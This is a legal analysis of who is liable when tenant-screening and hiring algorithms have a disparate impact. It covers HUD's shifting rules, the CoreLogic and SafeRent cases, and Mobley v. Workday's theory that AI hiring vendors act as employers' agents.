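Bias can also come from the training data or from the objective the developer set for the model. Rieke and colleagues gave the skewed delivery of housing ads on Facebook as an example, since the company did not collect data on its users' race. HUD had charged Facebook with housing discrimination earlier in 2019, and Upturn found it hard to see how HUD could have made that case under its proposed rule.

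HUD's requirement that the model predict a valid objective would exclude a pointless rule like the two-question one, but not a score that predicts missed rent well and still has an avoidable disparity. If the score's inputs passed the proxy check, the landlord would win before the court considered the plaintiff's alternative model.

It is hard to say how much the input defense would have protected anyone. HUD's explanation allowed the plaintiff to defeat it by showing that a factor was correlated with a protected class. Most useful factors are correlated with one to some degree, so a court that took this literally could have made the defense nearly worthless, while a court that insisted on a "close" proxy could have made it very hard to defeat. Rieke and colleagues complained that HUD had neither defined the term nor explained how to measure closeness, which would leave judges to settle statistical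 questions on which experts disagree.

The validation defense at least required someone to examine the model, but only for its accuracy, statistical soundness and inputs. The reviewer did not have to compare approval rates between groups. HUD seems to have borrowed some of the wording from the federal credit regulation. Upturn noted that the regulation lets a scoring system that meets a similar description consider an applicant's age. It does not give such a system general immunity. Battle and colleagues added that a company could alter a model after the review, or use it for something the reviewer had not validated, and that it was unlikely to keep paying the expert. Under HUD's draft, the plaintiff could still attack the review as incomplete or the reviewer as biased.

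### The clause on collecting data

Section 100.5(d) of the draft dealt with the data needed for any comparison between groups. It stated that nothing in HUD's rules required or encouraged collecting data on race, sex, disability or other protected characteristics. It also barred any adverse inference against a party that had not collected such data. An adverse inference is a court's assumption that missing evidence would have hurt the party who should have had it.

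HUD was concerned that disparate impact rules might push companies toward racial quotas, a danger the Supreme Court had mentioned in *Inclusive Communities*. The clause did not forbid testing, but it made it safer not to have data on applicants' group membership. A landlord who doesn't know each applicant's group cannot calculate the approval ratio, and neither can the plaintiff, unless she estimates group membership from names and addresses or gets the data elsewhere.

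Rieke and colleagues argued that the clause would discourage companies from building proper tests. They wrote that banks, hospitals, housing providers and employers routinely collect or infer race to find disparities, and that federal law requires mortgage lenders to do so. The clause's strictly legal effect might have been small, since courts mostly reserve adverse inferences for evidence that a party destroyed or withheld, but its effect on a cautious landlord could have been larger. Together with the vendor-reliance defense, the clause would have let a landlord use a model without knowing how it worked or what it did.

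### What happened to the proposal

HUD received 45,758 comments. In the final rule of September 24, 2020, HUD (2020) dropped all three algorithm defenses, concluding that they would likely have been "unnecessarily broad in their effect". It also expected the law on algorithms and machine learning to develop further and thought it premature to address them more directly. HUD kept the first sentence of the data clause but removed the bar on adverse inferences, because other laws may require data collection and the bar had caused confusion.

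HUD replaced the algorithm defenses with one for practices that predict outcomes. A lender accused of rejecting too many people from one group could show that the members it accepted defaulted at least as often as similar borrowers outside the group. HUD reasoned that if the lender had held the group to an unnecessarily strict standard, the members who met it would default less often.

This reasoning can go wrong because a group's average default rate depends on its mix of borrowers as well as the lender's cutoff. Suppose a lender accepts applicants with up to a 10 percent risk of default from one group, but only up to 8 percent from another, and each group has 100 accepted borrowers. In the first group, 80 borrowers have a 2 percent risk and 20 have a 10 percent risk, for an average of 3.6 percent. In the second, 20 have a 2 percent risk and 80 have an 8 percent risk, for an average of 6.8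 percent. The second group defaults more often despite facing the stricter standard, so the lender would pass HUD's test.

The 2020 defense still improved on the 2019 draft's treatment of third-party models in one way, because it applied regardless of who had built the model and required the user to have evidence of how its own decisions turned out for different groups. But the 2020 rule made cases harder to start. New America's *HUD's New Rule Paves the Way for Rampant Algorithmic Discrimination* argued that a plaintiff would need knowledge of the algorithm, including at least access to its code, to show the direct link the rule required between the algorithm and her injury.

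A federal court in Massachusetts blocked the rule on October 25, 2020, the day before it was due to take effect. According to HUD (2023), the court found that the outcome-prediction defense and several other changes risked "effectively neutering" disparate impact liability and were probably unsupported by precedent. The ruling was preliminary, and the court did not consider the vendor-reliance defense because HUD had already withdrawn it. Under a new administration, HUD later agreed with many of the criticisms. Its 2023 rule, which took effect that May, rescinded the 2020 rule and restored the 2013 test.

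HUD reversed course again on January 14, 2026, proposing to remove section 100.500 and leave disparate impact to the courts (HUD, 2026). It cited Executive Order 14281 and *Loper Bright*, the 2024 Supreme Court decision that courts need not defer to an agency's interpretation of a statute. HUD gave the public 30 days to comment instead of the usual 60, saying the removal would not change any requirements or affect any rights. Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *HUD Proposes to Rescind Fair Housing Act Disparate Impact Regulations* (2026) notes that HUD did not declare disparate impact claims invalid.

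In a supplement published on August 10, 2026, HUD (2026) also proposed to remove disparate impact from its rules under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, which bars discrimination by recipients of federal funds. It reopened comments for 60 days on those changes only. HUD complained that recipients may not know about a disparity unless they investigate, so the rules burden them with costs such as an impact analysis. The 2019 critics saw the same pressure to investigate as a benefit of liability. HUD also objects on constitutional grounds, because it fears that recipients who find a disparity will correct it by treating people differently according to race.

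No final rule appears to have followed by early December 2026, so the 2023 regulation still seems to be in force. Federal enforcement has weakened anyway. According to the National Apartment Association's *Federal Regulatory Changes Seek to Limit Disparate Impact Liability*, a HUD memorandum prioritizes claims of intentional discrimination over disparate impact claims.

### A targeted defense or no federal standard

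HUD's rules and proposals differ most in how they treat a landlord who cannot explain the score it bought. The table covers cases where the plaintiff has already shown a disparity.

| Rule | What the landlord has to show | If the landlord has no evidence about the score |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 rule, reinstated in 2023 | The score is necessary to a substantial, legitimate, nondiscriminatory interest | The landlord probably loses |
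| Vendor-reliance defense, 2019 draft | A recognized vendor, no control over the inputs, intended use | The landlord can still win |
| 2020 rule, never in force | The score advances a valid interest, or passes the outcome test | The landlord needs some evidence, but much less than under the 2013 rule |
| Removal, proposed in 2026 | Whatever the court requires | The result depends on the court |

Removing the standard would be much broader than the 2019 defense because it would affect every kind of housing practice, from zoning to occupancy limits. But it would not specifically favor a landlord who uses a secret model over one who uses a homemade checklist. Nixon Peabody's *HUD rescinds disparate impact regulations* (2026) advises housing providers that liability survives in the case law and that they must keep assessing their policies. The landlord's expected liability would probably fall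 because of uncertainty and weak enforcement, but not to zero. An audit might therefore still be worth its cost, which it never would be under an unconditional defense.

HUD's claim that removal would change no rights is therefore true only in a formal sense. Courts could lighten the landlord's burden at step two. The Supreme Court wrote in *Inclusive Communities* that defendants must have leeway to "state and explain" the valid interest behind a policy. A court could read this as requiring the landlord to prove its interest with evidence, as under the 2013 rule, or as requiring only a plausible explanation. If an explanation is enough, the vendor's silence would do little harm to the landlord's defense.

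Landlords could also try to revive the vendor-reliance defense as an argument about causation, since HUD presented it that way in 2019. Plaintiffs could reply that the landlord's own policy was to reject people with low scores. If a future HUD put the defense back into a regulation, courts would not have to follow it after *Loper Bright*, so securing the defense would require an act of Congress.

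## Tenant-screening companies in court: CoreLogic and SafeRent

When HUD argued in 2019 for suing the maker of a model instead of the landlord, it assumed that such a suit could succeed. Two cases have tested that assumption, both against the same company, which had changed its name from CoreLogic Rental Property Solutions to SafeRent Solutions by the time of the second. *Connecticut Fair Housing Center v. CoreLogic*, filed in 2018, concerned a filter for criminal records. The 2022 suit, *Louis v. SafeRent*, was over a secret tenant score. The company won the first case at trial in July 2023, and six days later a different federal judge refused to dismiss most of the second.

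### A filter for criminal records

In April 2016 Carmen Arroyo asked to move to a larger apartment in her building in Windham, Connecticut, so that her son Mikhail could live with her. An accident had left him unable to walk or talk. WinnResidential, which managed the building and more than 120,000 units nationwide, screened Mikhail with a CoreLogic product called CrimSAFE and turned him down. The reason was a pending shoplifting charge in Pennsylvania from before the accident. Arroyo did not learn the reason until about eight months later.

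In *Connecticut Fair Housing Ctr et al v. CoreLogic Rental Property Solutions, LLC*, the trial judge, Bryant (2023), described how CrimSAFE worked. It searches a database of more than half a billion records. The landlord fills in a grid that lists 36 types of offense and four levels of severity, from a felony conviction down to a minor charge. In each cell, the landlord enters how many years back a record should count, up to 99 for convictions and seven for charges. CrimSAFE then reports only the records that match these settings. It flagged Mikhail because WinnResidential had set it to look for charges like his.

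The on-site manager dealing with Arroyo saw the message "Record(s) Found" and an instruction to verify the records and follow the building's own policies. She couldn't see the charge, but WinnResidential's executives could. Every user could see it by default, but WinnResidential had hidden it from on-site staff because it feared that their commissions would influence decisions. CoreLogic withheld its proprietary method of matching records to people, and even its full report did not show which of the 36 offense types it had assigned to a record. A landlord could set a rule for each type but couldn't tell from the report which rule had flagged an applicant.

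For months Arroyo could not get an explanation from either company. In a rejection letter that never reached her, WinnResidential wrote that CoreLogic had not made the decision and could not explain it. The on-site manager gave her CoreLogic's phone number on a sticky note. CoreLogic would not release Mikhail's file without a power of attorney, which he was legally unable to grant. When Arroyo complained to the state's human rights commission, WinnResidential answered that it did not know the facts behind the criminal findings and trusted its vendor's results. Its regional manager later testified that the company could have obtained those facts. WinnResidential accepted Mikhail in June 2017, 14 months after rejecting him, and paid $50,000 to settle the complaint.

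Arroyo and the Connecticut Fair Housing Center, a nonprofit, then sued CoreLogic, alleging that CrimSAFE had a disparate impact on Hispanic and Black applicants. After a ten-day trial, Bryant ruled for CoreLogic without deciding whether CrimSAFE had that impact. She first asked whether CoreLogic itself "makes unavailable or denies" housing, which the plaintiffs had to prove under the Fair Housing Act. She found that the landlord decided which records mattered, who saw them, how staff reviewed them and whether to accept the applicant, so CoreLogic's connection to the decision was "tenuous". She also rejected the argument that CoreLogic was the landlord's agent, and plaintiffs have since made the same kind of argument against hiring-software vendors.

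Some evidence suggested that CoreLogic had a role in the decision. In a 2015 sales document, CoreLogic promised that CrimSAFE would deliver "an accept/decline leasing decision" and relieve staff of interpreting criminal records. The regional manager testified that he thought CrimSAFE decided who qualified, though Bryant did not find him credible. CoreLogic told landlords that the settings were up to them, but in a January 2019 summary it suggested that WinnResidential "possibly increase" its settings if it was having trouble with crime. Bryant gave more weight to the contract, the training and the newer materials, which all assigned the decision to the landlord. Those are good evidence of the landlord's formal authority, but the sales document is probably better evidence of how landlords expected to use CrimSAFE, since they paid extra for it partly to save their staff the work of judging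 records.

### The appeal

In *CFHC v. CoreLogic Rental Prop. Sols* (2026), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit rejected Bryant's threshold test but upheld her result. It held that the Fair Housing Act excludes no class of defendant, so a screening company can be liable in principle. The plaintiff must still prove, at step one of a disparate-impact case, that the defendant's practice proximately caused the injury. Under Supreme Court precedent, it isn't enough that the injury was foreseeable; there must be a direct relation, meaning the injury happens at the first step after the defendant's conduct.

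Arroyo could not meet this test because several steps separated what CoreLogic did from the denial. After CoreLogic supplied CrimSAFE, WinnResidential chose the settings, decided who would see the records and rejected the application.

Arroyo argued that CoreLogic could have prevented discrimination by limiting the settings, such as by excluding charges that never led to a conviction. Three weeks before the rejection, HUD had issued guidance that arrests without convictions cannot justify excluding a tenant. CoreLogic emailed its customers a summary and advised them to consult their lawyers, but kept the option in its product. The Second Circuit replied that federal credit-reporting law lets companies report charges that did not lead to a conviction for seven years, and that making this information available to landlords does not separately violate the Fair Housing Act.

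She also invoked the "cat's paw" theory from employment law, under which a biased supervisor's report can make an employer liable even if someone else did the firing. The court limited this theory to decision-makers who act as a "mere conduit" for another person. WinnResidential had applied its own policies, which "did not originate with CoreLogic".

Arroyo lost the rest of the case. Bryant had awarded $4,000 because CoreLogic's demand for a power of attorney made it impossible to get the file. The appeals court reversed the award because Arroyo never sent a guardianship document with a visible seal, even after CoreLogic told her it would accept one. It also held that the Connecticut Fair Housing Center had no standing to sue, since an organization cannot create its own injury by spending money to investigate and oppose a product. Rejected applicants rarely have the means to investigate a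 vendor, so the standing ruling removes a plausible challenger, although such a group can still help an applicant sue. Nearly eight years after the suit began, no court had decided whether CrimSAFE's effects on different groups were lawful.

### A score whose weights the landlord cannot see

Mary Louis and Monica Douglas are Black women who pay part of their rent with housing vouchers, which are public subsidies for people on low incomes. Both were looking for apartments in Massachusetts. In *Memorandum and Order on Defendants' Motions to Dismiss*, Judge Kelley (2023) had to accept their factual allegations as true at that stage of the case, so what follows is their account and not a finding.

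The SafeRent Score runs from 200 to 800 and is supposed to predict how well an applicant will perform as a tenant. It draws on credit history, bankruptcies, overdue accounts, payment records and evictions. The landlord picks a cutoff, and SafeRent returns a recommendation to accept, decline or accept with conditions. The landlord cannot change the formula, and SafeRent does not disclose its specific data sources or the weight of each factor.

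The plaintiffs argued that the score was likely to harm Black and Hispanic voucher holders because it relied heavily on credit history and ignored the vouchers, under which a housing agency pays the landlord directly. In October 2021, the median credit score was 612 for Black consumers, 661 for Hispanic consumers and 725 for white consumers. Louis's voucher covered about 69 percent of her rent, so most of what her landlord would receive did not depend on her credit.

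The landlord, Metropolitan Management Group, told Louis that it "cannot override the outcome" of the screening service, which "has denied" her tenancy. She had to take an apartment that cost $200 a month more, in an area with more crime. Douglas applied to a different landlord, which also rejected her after a SafeRent screening but accepted her on appeal. A landlord could evidently override the product's result, so Metropolitan's refusal was probably its own policy.

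Louis sued Metropolitan as well as SafeRent. In its motion to dismiss, SafeRent Solutions (2022) argued that the Fair Housing Act did not apply to it because landlords are responsible for housing decisions and it was not a landlord. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Statement of Interest of the United States* (2023) argued that the activities of tenant-screening companies fall "squarely within the statute's reach", but took no position on whether SafeRent had broken the law. It also opposed requiring plaintiffs to allege at the outset that a policy is "artificial, arbitrary, and unnecessary", arguing that this would force them to identify a less discriminatory alternative before the defendant had named the interest behind its policy.

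Kelley agreed that the Act could apply to SafeRent, because it prohibits making housing unavailable and does not limit liability to those who make the final decision. On the facts alleged, SafeRent alone controlled the calculation and effectively controlled who was approved. She therefore let the federal and state discrimination claims proceed against both companies. She dismissed only the consumer-protection claims against SafeRent, because the plaintiffs had not alleged conduct egregious enough to be unfair under Massachusetts law.

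SafeRent's secrecy worked against it at the start of the case. Both defendants objected that the complaint gave credit-score figures for the general population but none for actual rejections, and did not show that credit history rather than some other factor caused any disparity. Kelley answered that the plaintiffs could not know how SafeRent weighted each factor because the company would not reveal it, and she declined to penalize them for this "informational disadvantage". At trial, however, the plaintiffs would have had to prove the disparity and its cause, and they would have needed SafeRent's data to do so.

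Kelley addressed Bryant's decision in a footnote, noting that it came after a trial, while her own case had just begun, and that it concerned a different product.

| | CrimSAFE | SafeRent Score, as alleged |
|---|---|---|
| What the landlord controls | Which offenses count and for how long; the final decision | The cutoff; the final decision |
| What the vendor keeps secret | Its matching method and the offense type it assigned | The weights and the specific data sources |
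| How the court treated control | The landlord's choices broke the causal link to the vendor | The vendor's control of the formula supported a causal link |
| How the court treated secrecy | The vendor offered full records, which helped its defense | The vendor's refusal to disclose excused gaps in the complaint |
| Stage of the ruling | After trial, upheld on appeal | Before any evidence |

The two rulings are easier to reconcile on who controlled the criteria than on causation. Metropolitan's decisions also came between the vendor's work and the rejection, since it chose the cutoff and refused to hear an appeal. Kelley thought the harm could be traced to SafeRent "even if housing providers also play a role". The Second Circuit's first-step rule makes it harder to trace harm to a vendor when a landlord is also involved. Its decision binds federal courts in Connecticut, New York and Vermont,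 but not in Massachusetts.

### What SafeRent agreed to

SafeRent settled before trial and denied any wrongdoing. The *Class Action Settlement Agreement and Release* (2024) capped its total payment at $2.275 million. It allotted up to $1.1 million of this to the plaintiffs' lawyers, and the court later awarded them the full $1.1 million. The remaining $1.175 million had to cover administrative costs and $10,000 for each of the two named plaintiffs before the rest went to voucher holders who had lost Massachusetts apartments because of their scores.

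SafeRent also agreed to change its practices for five years. Landlords who use the affordable-housing version of its score now receive the underlying information about an applicant without a score or a recommendation. Landlords who use the other versions get a score only if they certify that the applicant does not have a voucher. SafeRent can resume scoring voucher holders only if the National Fair Housing Alliance, or another organization that both sides accept, finds the score valid for them.

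The agreement gives SafeRent a commercial reason to commission an outside test, because it can sell a score that passes. But SafeRent can also comply by leaving voucher holders unscored, without testing anything. The agreement's definitions do not explain what "valid" means, so a test of predictive accuracy alone might be enough. The terms do not protect Black and Hispanic applicants without vouchers, although the evidence about credit scores applies to them too. SafeRent may still supply other companies' ordinary credit scores for voucher holders if it identifies the source. The terms do not require SafeRent to reveal its weights.

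It is unclear how Louis's claims against Metropolitan ended. Kelley denied Metropolitan's motion to dismiss in full. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Louis v. SafeRent Solutions, LLC* describes the settlement as resolving the claims against both companies, but the agreement names SafeRent as the only settling defendant and releases only SafeRent and those connected with it.

### Are screening companies just suppliers of information?

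The screening companies' best argument is that a landlord may lawfully ask about an applicant's past, and somebody has to supply the answer. CoreLogic couldn't make WinnResidential accept anyone. If every supplier were liable whenever a customer misused a lawful record, liability would have no clear limit. The Second Circuit shared this concern, since many people's actions make housing harder to get and the Fair Housing Act does not provide a remedy for all of them.

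Holding CoreLogic liable might also have made things worse for applicants. CoreLogic also sells an unfiltered product, CrimCHECK. In one group of applicants, CrimCHECK found criminal records for 14 percent, while the filtered product, CrimSAFE, reported them for 6 percent. If filtering exposed the company to lawsuits and selling raw data did not, the company might stop filtering.

These arguments are much weaker for the SafeRent Score. A shoplifting charge exists whether or not CoreLogic reports it, but SafeRent creates a score of 480 by deciding which facts matter and how much. SafeRent also chose to leave out the voucher. The landlord can ignore the score, but it can't correct that choice or see how much difference it made.

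### When both companies can blame the other

In Arroyo's case the vendor escaped liability, but the landlord had already paid. If landlords could defend themselves by showing that they relied on a vendor, both companies might escape liability for the same rejection.

Under HUD's 2019 draft, a landlord had to show that it did not determine the model's inputs and methods. Under the Second Circuit's reasoning, a vendor can win by showing that the landlord's own choices came between the product and the rejection. Both showings could succeed with the SafeRent Score, because SafeRent sets the inputs and weights, while the landlord sets the cutoff and rejects the applicant. The tenant could then prove a large and avoidable disparity and still lose to both companies. That outcome would be less likely with CrimSAFE, because a landlord that fills in the grid probably determines the inputs or methods.

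Neither case closes the liability gap. Under Kelley's ruling, both companies could be held liable, but it was a preliminary decision by a trial judge, and the settlement ended the claims against SafeRent before the plaintiffs had to prove them. The Second Circuit left some room for a tenant with a secret score to sue the vendor. She could argue that the policy did originate with the vendor, and that a landlord that follows a score it doesn't understand and accepts no appeals is a mere conduit. The vendor would reply that the landlord still chose the cutoff, and that the court described the conduit theory in terms of discriminatory intent, which a disparate-impact plaintiff does not have to prove. Her argument would be stronger than Arroyo's, but far from certain to win.

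Under the Second Circuit's decision, a vendor benefits from leaving the important choices to its customers, though neither court rewarded the vendor for secrecy. If CoreLogic had tested its settings for disparities and blocked the worst ones, it would have had more influence over who got an apartment and a weaker argument that the landlord alone was responsible.

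## Suing the hiring-software vendor: Mobley v. Workday

Employers bought tests from outside publishers long before they bought AI. The Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, federal guidance issued in 1978, take nearly the opposite approach to the defense HUD proposed for landlords in 2019. An employer whose test has a disparate impact needs evidence that the test is valid, meaning that it measures or predicts something the job requires. The employer may use a study that the publisher ran, but may not substitute the publisher's reputation for evidence.

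Section 1607.7 of title 29 of the Code of Federal Regulations sets the conditions under which an employer can rely on a test publisher's study of how well scores predict job performance. The study must meet the Guidelines' technical standards, and job analyses must show that people in the employer's job do substantially the same major work as those the publisher studied. The study should also examine whether the test is fair to each race, sex and ethnic group that matters in the employer's labor market, although an employer that can't research fairness itself may temporarily rely on a study that lacks this evidence. Under the section, employers should check before buying a test that the publisher has the evidence and will share it.

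Section 1607.9 excludes as evidence the reputation of a test or its publisher, promotional literature, figures on how many others use the test, testimonials and the seller's credentials. HUD's 2019 draft would have protected a landlord partly because the vendor was a "recognized third party", which is close to relying on reputation.

An employer that buys a test without asking for the study may therefore lose at step two of a disparate-impact case. It can't safely avoid step one by keeping no figures either. CDF Labor Law's *AI Hiring Litigation* (2026) warns employers that a plaintiff or an agency may infer a disparity from missing data, the kind of inference that HUD's draft would have barred. The conditions on borrowed studies are hard to apply to AI, however, because the same matching software may score accountants and forklift drivers, and a study of one job is weak evidence about the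 other.

The Guidelines are losing federal support. After the Justice Department concluded in a June 2026 opinion that their framework is inconsistent with Title VII, the Office of Personnel Management removed references to them from its federal hiring regulations, effective July 31. NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References from Federal Hiring Regulations* describes the practical effect on private employers as limited. According to the law firm Seyfarth, the EEOC intends to rescind the interpretive parts of the Guidelines, but another firm, Ogletree, points out that putting this intention on the agency's agenda does not change the law. The Guidelines seem to remain in place for private employers for now.

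The loss of the guidance might matter less than the loss of the principle behind it. Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* reports that the Justice Department's opinion treats hiring procedures as "presumptively job-related". If courts agreed, an employer could often do without the publisher's study and would have much less reason to ask for one.

### What Mobley alleges and what the court has allowed

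The Guidelines cover the employer's responsibility but do not settle whether a rejected applicant can sue the company that made the test, which is the main question in *Mobley v. Workday*.

Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty with a disability, applied for more than a hundred jobs at companies using Workday's hiring platform. He says all of them rejected him, often within minutes and often before anyone at the employer had opened his file. In February 2023 he sued Workday, but none of the employers, in federal court in Northern California. He relied mainly on Title VII, the Age Discrimination in Employment Act (ADEA) and the Americans with Disabilities Act.

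Judge Rita Lin dismissed Mobley's first complaint in January 2024 but let him amend it. According to the law firm Proskauer, she found that his own experience was not enough to show that a specific practice caused a broad disparity, and that it was unclear whose use of the tools he was challenging. The EEOC then filed a brief supporting his amended complaint. In *Mobley v. Workday*, See and Tyman (2024) write that the brief also supported his novel theories of direct vendor liability.

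In July 2024, Lin rejected the theory that Title VII covered Workday as an employment agency, meaning a business that regularly finds workers for employers or jobs for workers. Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026) reports that this theory failed because nothing supported the claim that Workday recruited candidates. Lin let Mobley proceed on the theory that Workday was its customers' agent, because they had plausibly delegated to it their traditional job of rejecting and advancing applicants. Lin dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination but kept those based on disparate impact.

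In May 2025, Judge Lin preliminarily certified a nationwide collective of older applicants. This stage mainly decides who may receive notice of the case, and people must opt in to join an ADEA collective. In the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification*, Lin treated the alleged use of Workday's AI recommendations as a "unified policy" affecting all of the applicants, but left open the possibility of breaking up the collective later. Workday had disclosed that it processed about 1.1 billion applications during the period. Under the same court's *Order re Opt-In Plan*, people first fill in an online form listing the employers they applied to through Workday.

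In 2026 Workday argued that the ADEA lets employees, but not job applicants, bring disparate-impact claims. If that argument had succeeded, it would have ended the collective action. Judge Lin rejected the argument in a March 6 order, which Bussing sums up as "not much, carry on" in *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*.

Lin's June 22 ruling on California law may matter more to other vendors. According to Maatman, Brown and Underwood's *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*, the plaintiffs alleged that Workday designed, maintained and controlled its tools from its California headquarters. Lin held that these allegations were enough to bring Workday's conduct under the state's employment discrimination law, even for applicants who live elsewhere. She also let one plaintiff argue that the tools infer illness from signs such as medical leave.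 But she struck the theory that Workday was liable as an employer for using the same tools to hire its own staff, because the plaintiffs had added it without her permission.

At each of these stages, Lin largely assumed that the plaintiffs' allegations were true. Workday denies liability, and no court has found that its software discriminated against anyone.

| Question | What the plaintiffs allege | Where it stands in December 2026 |
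|---|---|---|
| Is Workday the employers' agent? | Employers delegate screening and rejection to its software | Plausible enough to proceed; not proved |
| Do the tools have a disparate impact? | They disadvantage applicants by race, sex, age or disability | Claims proceeding; no finding |
| Did the tools process everyone in the age collective? | The tools scored, sorted, ranked or screened each of them | Workday disputes it; hearing in March 2027 |
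| Can applicants bring age claims for disparate impact? | The ADEA covers them | Lin has ruled that they can; Workday asked in March to appeal |
| Does California law reach applicants elsewhere? | Workday ran the tools from California | Allowed on the facts alleged |

### How delegation makes a vendor an agent

Title VII defines an "employer" to include "any agent" of an employer but doesn't define "agent". *Algorithm as Agent* (Cheng-chi Chang, 2026) takes a definition from the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of the common law, which is the law judges have built up through their decisions. That definition has four requirements.

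1. The employer agrees that the vendor should act for it. It does so by signing a contract and uploading its job postings.
2. The vendor acts on the employer's behalf. Screening applicants serves the employer's hiring goals.
3. The employer has a right to control the vendor's work.
4. The vendor agrees to act, which it can show simply by doing the screening.

The third requirement is the hardest to meet, because an employer can hardly direct a proprietary model if it can't see how the model ranks people. The vendor can therefore argue that it is an independent contractor, not an agent. HUD's 2019 draft used the same lack of control to excuse the landlord, so a secret model could protect both the vendor and its customer.

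Chang replies that the legal test is whether the employer has a right of control, even if it never uses it. Under the Restatement, an agent may exercise professional judgment that the principal has no right to direct. Employers can still turn features off, change their settings, audit the results, override a rejection or cancel the contract. Chang uses the term "Functional Control Inversion" for this arrangement, in which the employer hands over the screening and the vendor's judgment then largely determines the outcome.

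An employer can't use some of these powers if the vendor's contract restricts audits, and Loring and Sevener report that many contracts do. Any customer can cancel a subscription, so the power to cancel doesn't by itself distinguish an agent from an ordinary supplier. The theory depends much more on what the employer has delegated.

Lin distinguished Workday from the maker of a spreadsheet program that an employer uses to sort workers by birth date and filter out everyone over forty. The spreadsheet maker is not the employer's agent, because its program only carried out the employer's instruction. As Lin read the complaint, Workday's software was "participating in the decisionmaking process" when it recommended some candidates and rejected others.

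Chang extends this into a test of "decisional weight". Under this test, a vendor is an agent if its software rejects people before anyone looks at them, but not if it supplies a searchable list of candidates. If the software only recommends candidates, the vendor's status depends on whether recruiters judge for themselves or almost always follow the recommendations. A developer that publishes a model for anyone to download is not an agent of an employer that runs it, because the employer has delegated nothing to the developer.

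Mobley sued only Workday, but his agency theory allows suits against the vendor as well as the employer. The words "any agent" widen the definition of an employer without excusing the company that delegated the task. That company can still be challenged over its own use of the software to screen people. Fellows (2026), in *The Workday AI litigation moves forward*, therefore tells employers to expect to remain targets of discrimination suits even if vendors become liable too.

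California law leads to a similar result on slightly different grounds. Workday argued that an agent's liability had to depend on its customer's. Lin relied on *Raines v. U.S. Healthworks*, a 2023 California Supreme Court decision that makes a business agent directly liable for its own part in regulated activities. Under that rule, an applicant would not have to win against an employer before holding the vendor liable. This matters most when a vendor deliberately builds a tool to exclude a group without its customers' knowledge. The customers may be liable for the disparity even though only the vendor intended it.

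### Does the theory survive *Loper Bright*?

Workday has used *Loper Bright*, the 2024 decision on deference to agencies, to attack the age claims, arguing that an earlier ruling for job applicants rested on deference to the EEOC. Lin answered that the ruling did not depend on that deference. On March 27, 2026, Chang notes, Workday renewed the argument and asked for permission to appeal immediately. The same argument might seem to work against vendor liability, since the EEOC supported Mobley in 2024 and removed its guidance on AI in hiring in January 2025.

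Chang argues that it does not, because neither the complaint nor Lin's orders relied on deference for the agency theory. In *Nationwide Mutual v. Darden* (1992), the Supreme Court told lower courts to give undefined common-law terms in a statute their settled common-law meaning. Under *Loper Bright*, judges must find a statute's single best meaning, and for the word "agent" that leads them to *Darden* and then to the Restatement. The EEOC's withdrawal changes none of those sources, and courts can still give its 2024 brief whatever weight its reasoning deserves.

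This is convincing on deference, but it leaves open what "any agent" covers. In *Miller v. Maxwell's International* (1993), the Ninth Circuit, whose decisions bind Lin, held that supervisors are not personally liable under Title VII, although a supervisor is plainly an agent in the ordinary sense. Lin distinguished *Miller* because it aimed to protect individuals of limited means, and Workday is not such an individual. Chang agrees, and cites decisions from other courts that applied agent theories to outside organizations, including some that ran pension or insurance plans. But the statute uses the same two words for a supervisor and a software company, so a textual argument needs a reason in the text to treat them differently, and concern for individuals' finances is not one. An appeals court could well accept Lin's distinction, but *Loper Bright* doesn't make it easier to defend.

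Chang also finds strong support in the fact that Lin, California's regulators and the plaintiffs' lawyers agree. California's October 2025 rules define an agent as anyone who exercises "a function traditionally exercised by the employer", including through automated systems. The rules matter in their own right, but Chang seems generous in calling the three drafters independent. The regulators finished after Lin had ruled, and the lawyers had good reason to plead a theory she had already accepted.

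### Workday's answer

On November 10, 2026, Workday opposed certification of the nationwide classes and asked Lin to break up the age collective, which more than 15,000 people had joined. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarizes the filings. Workday calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge" and argues that recruiters at each employer decide whom to reject, so a court would have to assess agency job by job.

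Chang's test helps Workday here. If a recommendation makes the vendor an agent only where recruiters almost always follow it, the same software could make Workday an agent at one company and only a supplier at another. The case covers hundreds of employers, which turn the features on and choose their own settings. The three features also come from two companies and were trained on different data. Candidate Skills Match compares a résumé with a job posting. Spotlight and Fetch come from HiredScore, which Workday bought in 2024. Spotlight measures how well an application fits a job, and Fetch finds past applicants for recruiters.

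Lin has so far taken a broader view. When she added the HiredScore features to the collective in July 2025, she considered what the software did in the hiring process rather than which company had written it. Workday may exclude a customer by showing that the customer received no scores or rankings, or never used them to screen anyone. She deferred the argument that the features score people in materially different ways.

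Workday also argues that no evidence shows its AI processed the overwhelming majority of the people in the collective. Of the employers in the plaintiffs' declarations, 112 had turned on a challenged feature and nearly 500 had not, yet applicants reported rejection or silence from both groups. This weakens any claim that a quick rejection must have come from the AI, but it does not show that the scores were harmless, because most applications for most jobs fail anyway. It would be useful to compare whether older applicants fared worse, relative to younger ones, at employers with the features on than at employers with them off.

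A more general objection is that vendor liability would burden the whole software industry, including companies that have little influence over hiring. Chang points out that staffing agencies and recruiters have long faced agency liability without collapsing, and that pure toolmakers would fall outside the test. Vendors and employers could then divide the cost by contract. But that depends on fairly equal bargaining power, and Loring and Sevener found that vendors routinely require customers to indemnify them. An employer might therefore pay for the vendor's flaw as well as its own conduct.

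If a vendor's liability depends on how much its output influences hiring decisions, vendors may also change how they design and describe their products. A vendor can call its output a suggestion, leave every setting to the customer and avoid learning how often recruiters follow the suggestions. The tenant-screening company CoreLogic won largely because its customer had made the important choices. Chang replies that courts should look at what recruiters do rather than at how the contract describes it, but applicants would then need evidence of how each employer's recruiters behave.

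### The bias tests that Workday did not have to hand over

Workday had tested its software for bias, and the plaintiffs asked for the data, the testing code and the results during discovery, the stage at which each side can demand evidence from the other. Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler denied the request in an order filed on May 29, 2026. She held that attorney-client privilege protected all of it, Maatman and colleagues report in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*.

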